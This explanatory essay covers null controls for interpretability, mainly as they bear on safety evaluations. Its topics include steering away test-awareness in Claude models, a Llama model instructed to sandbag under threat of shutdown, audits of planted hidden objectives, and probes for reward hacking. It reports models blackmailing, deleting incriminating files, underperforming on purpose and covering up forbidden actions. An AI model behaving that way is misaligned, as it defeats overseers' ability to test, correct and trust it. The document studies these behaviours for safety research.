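Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early version of the model with the final one, using an SAE trained on the model's middle layer. The researchers ranked latents by how much their average activation on the staged scenarios had risen, then looked through the top ten for anything notable. They chose four, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The same lists also contained latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files, so the researchers chose the four partly because they fitted the idea of test awareness.

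To see whether these latents affect behaviour, the team tested 14 vectors. Ten were SAE latents (the four above and six more with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream"). The other four were contrastive vectors, each made from two prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and the other as "having a conversation with a user". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time while the model worked through 100 scenarios.

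Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of its replies that it might be in a test, and it never took a misaligned action. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also led to misaligned actions. The highest rates were 8–9% of scenarios, and most of the others were 1–5% or zero. As a control, the team subtracted ten random SAE latents of the same length as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions.

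This result supports the chosen vectors, because it shows that steering Sonnet 4.5 by this amount does not always make it misbehave. But ten latents are a small sample. If a quarter of all latents could cause misaligned actions, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The random latents also matched only the SAE latents in length. Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the four contrastive vectors, so the comparison is looser for those.

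The bigger gap is that there is no control for the labels. The latent labelled "fake or suspicious content" promotes the words "fake", "suspicious" and "fraud", and many of the scenarios involve fraud. Subtracting it may make the model less likely to recognise tests, or only less likely to recognise wrongdoing. Anthropic accepts that its vectors might mix test awareness with ethical behaviour. It considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad conduct. However, people wrote the labels from those same texts, so the texts can't independently confirm them. A more direct check would be to steer with fraud or scam latents that are unrelated to testing.

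The steering seems to have done something other than remove a belief about being tested. In one transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for misaligned replies. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model carry out whatever actions were available, or degraded its reasoning. The researchers also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the text. The 8–9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

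The team also analyzed 1,000 replies that an earlier version of the model produced without steering, and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activations of the four latents predicted which replies were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, but on scenarios about financial crime the number stayed at zero. Anthropic took this as a sign that test awareness does not fully account for the model's good behaviour.

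### Weaker effects in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic ran similar experiments on two later models, with different controls. The table covers the honeypot scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 and automated audits for the Opus models. In these audits, another AI system puts the model through many situations and grades its behavior.

| Model | Vectors suppressed | Control vectors | Misaligned behaviour after suppression | Misaligned behaviour with control vectors |
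|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | SAE latents and contrastive vectors | Ten random SAE latents | Up from 0% to at most 8–9% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | SAE latents and contrastive vectors | Random SAE latents | Up modestly | Up, but by less |
| Opus 4.6 | Contrastive vectors only | Contrastive vectors from neutral sentences | Up moderately for one vector | Much smaller effects |

The control mattered most for Opus 4.5. Because random latents also raised the audit scores, Anthropic concluded that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from steering itself. On separate tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving users, several vectors made the model behave better and several made it behave worse, but random latents sometimes changed the scores by as much. Without the random latents, an evaluator could easily have picked out the vectors that worsened behavior and reported them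 as evidence of hidden misalignment. A blackmail scenario was the only test where some of the chosen vectors slightly increased misaligned actions and the random ones did not.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a better-matched control. The researchers made the control vectors in the same way as the real ones, but from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls preserve any effect of the procedure itself but leave out the content about testing. One of the four real vectors, which contrasts testing with conversation, clearly stood out from the controls. When the researchers suppressed it, the model cooperated more often with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers.

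Anthropic points out that even this result can be interpreted in two ways. The model may behave worse when it believes a situation is real, in which case ordinary tests make it look safer than it is. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would do the same in real use. The control built from neutral sentences about trains can't show which interpretation is right, because it controls only for the method, not for the meaning of the vector.

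The Opus 4.6 experiments also show how hard it is to remove test awareness. Steering nearly eliminated mentions of testing in the blackmail scenario, but an activation oracle still flagged awareness in a fairly high share of the transcripts. If those flags are correct, the fact that blackmail stayed close to zero throughout shows little about how Opus 4.6 would act if it believed the scenario was real. The oracle measure may instead have a high rate of false alarms, because, like the autoencoder measure, it flags a transcript if any of 50 tokens suggests awareness, so rare errors add up.

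Similar concerns have continued with later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic still underestimates test awareness, and that its evaluators are mostly models from the same family and may share assumptions.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked the method on a model for which the right answer is known. They trained a language model to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when it recognises a test but not in ordinary use. They then steered it with a vector computed from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code during tests as it would in deployment. Anthropic used contrastive prompts from this work for both Opus models. The experiment is good evidence that such vectors can suppress a reaction to tests, although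 a code-formatting habit is much simpler than a decision about blackmail. The experiment doesn't validate the SAE latents or their labels.

### Steering a model that underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, for example to hide dangerous knowledge. Anthropic tested both Opus models on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology knowledge, while suppressing directions for test awareness and for refusal, and found no significant change in accuracy. This is evidence against sandbagging only if suppressing those directions would have restored a sandbagging model's accuracy.

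*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small experiment on such a model. The researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to get as many answers wrong as possible, telling it that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent. Its accuracy on 1,000 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered it with 15 SAE latents, chosen by their labels:

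- Five related to sandbagging, deception or testing, such as "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage".
- Five related to expertise, truthfulness or following instructions.
- Five were unrelated, with labels about pirates, glass, anime, Japanese emoticons and probability word problems.

The researchers tried each latent at two strengths in both directions, and measured recovery as

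$$\frac{\text{steered accuracy}-15.6\%}{58.6\%-15.6\%}.$$

For comparison, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model it was now deployed and didn't need to worry about being shut down. The accuracies in the last column can be calculated from the reported recovery rates.

| Intervention | Group | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems", subtracted | Unrelated | 26.3% | 26.9% |
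| "Intentional misrepresentation…", subtracted | Sandbagging | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons…", added | Unrelated | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Extra sentence in the prompt | None | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The best latent came from the unrelated group, and a plain sentence worked more than three times as well as that latent. The top two latents differed by about seven questions in 1,000. Anyone who had tested only the latent for intentional misrepresentation could have reported that suppressing a model's deceptive intent recovers a quarter of its hidden ability.

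Even the recovery of about a quarter of the lost accuracy may be the result of guessing. Questions in this benchmark have four options, so random guessing gives 25%. Llama scored well below that while sandbagging because it avoided many correct answers that it could otherwise give. Steering that only made its choices random would raise accuracy to 25%, which is a recovery of 22% under the formula. Steering with each of the three latents in the table brought accuracy to within two percentage points of 25%, and sampling error alone is about 1.4 points. Doubling the strength of the emoticon latent didn't help, with a recovery of 20.7%. A better test would check whether the steered model does best on the questions that it gets right when it isn't sandbagging. If it is guessing, it should do equally well on all of them.

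The researchers interpret their results more favourably, though they call them mixed and accept that steering may only have added "more targeted noise". They report that the latents related to sandbagging did slightly better than the unrelated ones and about as well as those for expertise. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a workshop paper on the same model, concludes that steering with latents related to evaluations can partially uncover sandbagging. That may be true of the group averages, but five latents per group are too few to establish a slight difference, and the label on an individual latent poorly predicted its effect.

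Steering can fail to reveal sandbagging that is certainly present, which matters for interpreting the biology result on the Opus models. Anthropic's vectors may work better than these latents, and a model instructed to fail may differ from one that sandbags of its own accord. But until someone shows that Anthropic's vectors restore the scores of a sandbagging Claude, an unchanged score is weak evidence that Claude isn't sandbagging.

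### Audits of models with planted objectives

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask an auditor to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can compare auditors with and without interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a game with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's hidden motivation produced dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To win, an automated auditor had to identify the motivation behind all of them.

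In earlier rounds, some interpretability tools enabled the auditor to win by helping it trace the odd habits back to the training data that had caused them. In a real audit such data may be rare or may not exist, so the later experiment withheld it. The auditor then won 12–15% of the time with descriptions from natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

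The comparison is fair because the other auditors also had tools and the researchers trained the autoencoders on generic text. It supports the claim that the descriptions help, but it doesn't quite show that they help by revealing the hidden motivation in the activations, since they also give an auditor many extra ideas to follow up. A suitable null control would give the auditor descriptions of activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had read the same conversations. If the auditor still won 12% of the time, the help would not be coming from the planted motivation in the activations.

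### Harmful requests and simple probes

In monitoring, unlike auditing, the developer already knows what to look for. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared ordinary linear probes, trained directly on the model's activations, with probes that could use only a few SAE latents. The ordinary probes did better, especially on types of prompt that had not appeared in training. As a result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

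A simple probe is a more demanding baseline than a random direction. An SAE latent for harmful requests might easily beat a random direction and still be a worse detector than a probe that takes minutes to train. That result would reveal little about whether SAE latents are real features of the model, but it would give a developer who has labelled examples of the behaviour little reason to detect it with an SAE and the labels on its latents.

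Developers now use both SAE latents and probes for monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored transcripts from the model's training using SAE latents for concepts such as reward hacking (earning a reward through a loophole instead of doing the task), deception and distress. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes that detect reward hacking efficiently enough to run in real time.

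### The labs' present positions

Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety, judging its progress by empirical feedback.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they do write catches less. Another is a growing number of real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what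 drove the model's decisions in these cases. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations directly.

Controls have often performed as well as the real method, so evaluating these tools matters as much as deploying them. Anthropic says it tries to confirm findings from autoencoder descriptions by independent methods before fully trusting them.

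### Which control each safety use needs

How much a missing control matters depends on what someone does with the explanation.

| Use | Example | Null control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a hypothesis | Finding latents that became more active during training | The same search on data or models without the suspected problem |
| Detecting a known behaviour | Flagging reward hacking in transcripts | Similar transcripts without the behaviour, and random directions fitted to the same examples |
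| Certifying that a behaviour is absent | Concluding that a model does not sandbag | The tool and a randomised version of it, both applied to models known to have the behaviour |

An explanation used only as a hypothesis needs the fewest controls, because a wrong label wastes only the time spent checking it. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the autoencoder's descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible, which was then evidence in its own right. Repeating the search on unrelated data is still worthwhile, since it shows how often the method produces interesting labels when there is nothing relevant to find. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic repeated its search on random chat questions. Activations also changed a lot on these questions, but mostly in latents for conversation formatting.

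A safety assessment can go wrong when it treats a latent's label as a finding. In Opus 4.5, a latent labelled "fraud/deception" fired when users asked the model to play a human character, even in an innocent exercise for training call-centre staff. Anthropic called this somewhat concerning and could not rule out that the model regarded the role-play as deceptive. But many of the texts that most activate the latent describe someone assuming a false identity. The latent may respond to assumed identities of any kind, in which case the concern comes from the label. Testing it on texts about actors or pen names, which involve assumed identities without fraud, would help distinguish these explanations.

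For detection, a feature's label hardly matters, because a developer can measure the detector's errors on labelled transcripts. Random directions are needed for comparison because fitting a classifier can make almost any direction look useful, as Hsu and colleagues' experiments showed. The transcripts without the behaviour should resemble those on which the detector will run. Anthropic reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, against less than 1% of ordinary chats. Real coding sessions are a better comparison than chats, and those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked are consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. The 26% is clearly above that range, but the 16% is only just outside it.

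Certifying absence is the most demanding use, because a tool that detects nothing gives the same result on a safe model as on a dangerous one. The developer has to know how often the tool finds the behaviour when it is present. Take the auditors that found the planted motivation 15% of the time, and suppose that they never raise a false alarm. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of a hidden objective, and whose auditor finds nothing, should lower that estimate to

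$$\frac{0.5\times 0.85}{0.5\times 0.85+0.5}\approx 46\%.$$

Repeating the audit would lower it further, but only to the extent that the audits miss different things. Noticing that something is wrong is also easier than identifying the exact motivation, so a real audit may be more informative than this. Even so, no feature tool has yet shown a detection rate high enough to support such a conclusion alone. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but it combines the alignment assessment with two other arguments. One is based on what experience with earlier models and the incentives in training would lead one to expect, and the other on the model's limited ability to undermine the assessment.

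## How to choose a null control and read its result

A null control that is too easy to beat can let a worthless explanation pass a safety assessment, and one that keeps part of what it should remove may cause a good explanation to fail. People also misread the results of well-built controls, mostly when the explanation's score is close to the control's.

### One trained network against many random ones

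Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, show how an untrained model can seem to understand film reviews. They averaged the activations in each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, over the text of a review and trained linear probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. But probes on copies of BERT with random weights also beat guessing, and those on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer. Individual words such as "awful" or "wonderful" probably reveal much of the answer, as with SAEBench's probes on an untrained model.

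Their proposed test replaces guessing with a group of random networks. The researcher runs the whole procedure on $B$ networks with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. If $T$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of random network $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

The December 2025 version of the paper used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. A trained layer is significant at the 5% level only if it scores higher than all 20, and a single random network that matches or beats it raises the p-value to 0.095. The trained model's lead grew in the later layers, so these may well contain learned information about sentiment that 20 random networks were too few to confirm. With 99 random networks, four could match or beat a trained layer and its p-value would still be 0.05.

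Some findings remained significant under this test. In BERT, probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always picks the most common tag. In another experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings this time, but probes on the trained model's final layers still did better by about 25 standard deviations.

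### Many explanations for the same data

A significant result shows that random weights rarely match an explanation's score. Other explanations of the same trained network might match it easily. Méloux and colleagues describe this in terms of the questions that an explanation should answer, such as "what happens to the output if we delete this neuron?" The error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(N),\,S_e(q))\big],$$

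where $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, $D$ measures the difference, and $\mu$ is the set of questions the researcher chose. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error. If several do, it is non-identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't help.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, both fire on legal text, and the network writes in a legal style if either fires. One researcher proposes that A is responsible, and another proposes B. The usual test deletes everything outside the proposed mechanism and checks whether the behaviour remains. Both claims pass, and both would easily beat a random network. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. Deleting each neuron alone shows that both claims are wrong. If A were responsible, deleting it would end the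 legal style, but the style remains because B still fires. The claim about B fails in the same way.

SAEs have a similar problem. If four decoder directions lie in a plane at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, a vector at 45° can be written as a weighted sum of either the inner two or the outer two. Both codes reconstruct the vector perfectly with two latents, but someone labeling the active latents would describe different ones in each case. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a general version, in which a second encoder for the same dictionary uses equally few latents and meets the same limit on reconstruction error.

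For these reasons, Méloux and colleagues regard beating a random network as a very low bar. They recommend reporting the whole set of explanations that fit equally well, and testing against more specific alternatives, such as a network with one re-randomised block or a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these alternatives need no more than one forward pass. But the null has to suit the score. A random rotation of the activations is among the nulls that need the least compute, and it works for claims about single neurons, as Bau and colleagues' experiment showed. It can't test a linear probe, because the probe learns the rotated direction and scores the same.

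### Random directions and shuffled labels

Eftekharizadeh compared the same effect with two nulls, one stricter than the other. The study tested whether a model explaining its answer afterwards uses any of what caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying an expert had judged a particular wrong option to be right. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

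Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions that encode which option the expert named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the variation between activations for different expert opinions. Removing the relevant direction moved the model's next-word predictions at the start of its explanation towards those it makes when the expert names a different option. The shift was only 0.28% of the full difference, but clearly distinguishable from zero.

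| | Covariance-matched direction | Shuffled-label direction |
|---|---|---|
| How it is made | A random draw with the same covariance as the activations | The same fitting procedure, after scrambling which option the expert named |
| What it keeps | The overall shape of the activations | Whatever the fitting procedure produces without the right labels |
| Size of its edits, compared with the real direction | About 1.9 times | 0.83 to 1.04 times |
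| Result | The real direction had a clearly larger effect in all three seeds | It reproduced 61–76% of the real effect |

The result would have looked solid with only the covariance-matched null, especially since that null made larger edits than the real direction. But the result did not hold up against the shuffled-label null. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that a null should reproduce clearly less than half of the effect, and the shuffled-label null did not meet that criterion.

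The shuffled null is stricter because it is built from the same activation differences as the real direction, so it lies along directions in which expert opinions change the model's state. It may be too strict for the same reason. If the expert's choice accounts for 95% of those differences, almost any weighted sum of them will still lie mostly in the small space that encodes the choice, and removing the shuffled direction could remove some of the information being tested. With at most seven options, that space has at most six dimensions. In six dimensions, an average of one sixth of a random direction's squared length lies along any given direction. That overlap probably doesn't explain the whole 61–76%, but it may explain some of it. Shuffling also changes how often each pair of options occurs together, which is why Eftekharizadeh treats the shuffled null as a stress test.

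The two nulls are most useful together, because an effect that beats only the random direction could still come from the fitting procedure. An effect that beats both is hard to dismiss. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the real direction beat both nulls when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the direction instead of deleting it. But its larger effect is weak evidence, because its edits were about three times as large as the shuffled null's and twelve times as large as the random null's.

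### Do two dictionaries agree by chance?

If an SAE finds directions that the network really uses, a second SAE with a different random start should find many of the same ones. The usual measure matches each decoder direction with a similar one in the other dictionary and averages the cosines. Random dictionaries also agree to some extent, because each direction has thousands of candidates to match. For $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the best cosine is slightly below

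$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

Liu derived a more exact version that predicts the agreement of simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03%. The chance level depends heavily on the number of dimensions. It was about 0.30 in Liu's small 128-dimensional transformer, but would be only about 0.09 for the Gemma SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, which have 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions. An agreement of 0.30 would therefore be no better than chance in the small model but well above chance in Gemma.

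*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every agreement score next to the score for random dictionaries. Like Liu, the paper found that reconstruction can appear to have converged while agreement between decoders is still close to the random level. In this paper, the agreement was within 1.5% of that level. Agreement about when latents fire improved even more slowly. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, uses the same kind of baseline.

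Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report high average agreement between runs, about 0.80, but an average can hide large differences between latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found such differences across several models and SAE types in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Latents that reappeared in other runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In artificial data, groups of latents that did not reappear covered the same small subspace in every run but divided it differently. A label on one of these latents describes an arbitrary choice among several equally good ways to divide the subspace, which is another case of non-identifiability.

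A random dictionary is a weak null in one respect: it is untrained, so it doesn't control for agreement produced by the training procedure. When Liu re-initialised inactive latents during training, that procedure raised agreement to 0.888 by the tenth epoch, far above chance, before agreement fell below the level of ordinary training. Agreement between two SAEs also doesn't show that the network learned the shared directions. Both SAEs see the same activations, and two SAEs trained on an untrained network could agree on directions for common tokens.

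*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* provides a null that includes SAE training, for use when SAEs track a model through fine-tuning. Researchers often retrain the SAE at each checkpoint and interpret any movement of its directions as a change in the model. The control retrains the SAE with the same settings on an unchanged model, so any movement must come from retraining.

### Searching 73,728 latents for one concept

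Suppose a researcher wants to find a latent for deception. They have 1,000 texts, half of them deceptive, and they correlate each of 73,728 latents with the deceptive label. Suppose also that none of the latents has anything to do with deception. Each correlation then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of texts. The largest of $m$ such correlations is about

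$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 73{,}728}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.15.$$

With 100 texts it is about 0.47. These figures are slightly too high for an average search. A closer calculation gives 0.14 and 0.41. In a small study, the best latent can correlate strongly with a concept it has no connection to.

The table shows how large a correlation must be before chance would produce it only 5% of the time.

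| Texts | One latent chosen in advance | Best of 73,728 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A researcher who applied the single-latent cutoff to the whole dictionary would find about 3,700 "deception latents" by chance, or 5% of all latents, and could then pick the few with the most convincing labels.

A permutation test on the maximum corrects for searching over many latents. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran one in their search for latents that respond to philosophical answers. The researcher shuffles the labels 999 times, each time recomputing all 73,728 correlations and recording only the largest. The best latent in the real data is significant at the 5% level if at most 49 of the shuffled maxima equal or exceed its correlation.

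Shuffling is safer than the formula because it uses the latents' real activations, which are mostly zero. Suppose only 2 of 100 texts are deceptive and a latent fires on exactly one text. There is a 2% chance that this text is deceptive, which would give a correlation of 0.70, far above the cutoff of 0.45. About 20 of every 1,000 such latents would therefore reach 0.70 by luck. The formula misses this because it assumes the correlations are roughly normally distributed, but the shuffled data would also contain many correlations of 0.70.

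Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared raw differences in activation, because dividing each shuffle's result by its own spread would have inflated the null. They shuffled individual answers, but each prompt had 100 answers, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so shuffling whole prompts would have been stricter. Their observed difference was about 22 times the average shuffled maximum, so it would probably have survived the stricter test, but a weaker result might not have. If the 1,000 texts in the deception example came from only 100 sources, they could behave more like 100 texts, and the cutoff would rise from 0.15 towards 0.45.

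The shuffled runs also have to repeat every other choice the researcher made after seeing the data, such as the layer or the steering strength. It is often simpler to search in one part of the data and test the best candidate in another. In Eftekharizadeh's study, removing the expert direction from Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of +0.0018 on the data used for design choices, with an interval that excluded zero. On the held-out test data, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. *PhysSAE* goes further and stores timestamped copies of its predictions, thresholds and scoring code before anyone trains the networks for the final test.

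The maximum test limits the chance of even one false discovery, which is too strict for someone who wants a list of 50 candidates and can tolerate a few mistakes. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes using knockoffs instead. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activations that keeps the latent's relations to the other latents but has no connection of its own to the label. If the selection procedure picks 50 original latents and five knockoffs, about five of the 50 are probably false discoveries.

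### Reading ties and wins

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two methods are equal, though researchers often read it that way. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE scored 0.03 higher on single-latent probing than their matched SAE with a frozen decoder. With three seeds each, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. The frozen SAE could therefore be slightly better, or a third of the trained SAE's lead over guessing could come from its learned decoder. To show equality, a researcher would have to choose in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, perhaps 0.02, and show that the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Even detecting a true difference of 0.03 reliably would take roughly ten seeds per method.

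A tie can also come from a score that cannot detect the difference, either because it is too noisy, like some of those in Chanin's audit, or because it ignores the property under test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. Linear CKA is a common measure of how similar two networks' activations are, and some researchers use it to support a particular mapping between them. The paper fitted such a mapping and then rotated it at random. The mapping's predictions became worse than predicting the average, but CKA didn't change, because its formula doesn't include the mapping. Testing the score first on a positive control, a case where the difference is known to exist, would reveal this kind of flaw.

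The control may also have kept some of what it was supposed to remove. For example, the soft-frozen decoder lets a supposedly random direction move 37 degrees. Researchers can check for this by comparing several strengths of the control. If the score falls steadily as more is removed, the milder versions still contained learned structure. If the score stays level even when nothing learned remains, the tie is real, at least as measured by that score.

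Beating a control needs as much care to interpret as tying with it, because some controls are so weak that almost anything beats them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trained SAEs on four layers of two Pythia models and labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when it fired. It accepted a label if the token was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 null latents, including random directions and latents that almost never fire. But most of these were easy to reject, and even the null made by adding noise to a real latent had lost most of its link to any token.

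The study then deleted 405 of the most strongly labelled latents, one at a time, and checked whether this hurt predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of control latents that fired about as often and as strongly but had other labels. So the labels carry causal information, but more than half of those tested failed this second test after passing the first.

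The deletion test itself might have caused some of those failures. To check, the study deleted directions constructed to affect the labelled token. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of them, so it should have detected most latents with a similarly strong effect. On Pythia-410M, deleting the constructed directions often had the opposite of the expected effect, so a failure on that model is weak evidence against the label. Activating latents where they are normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.
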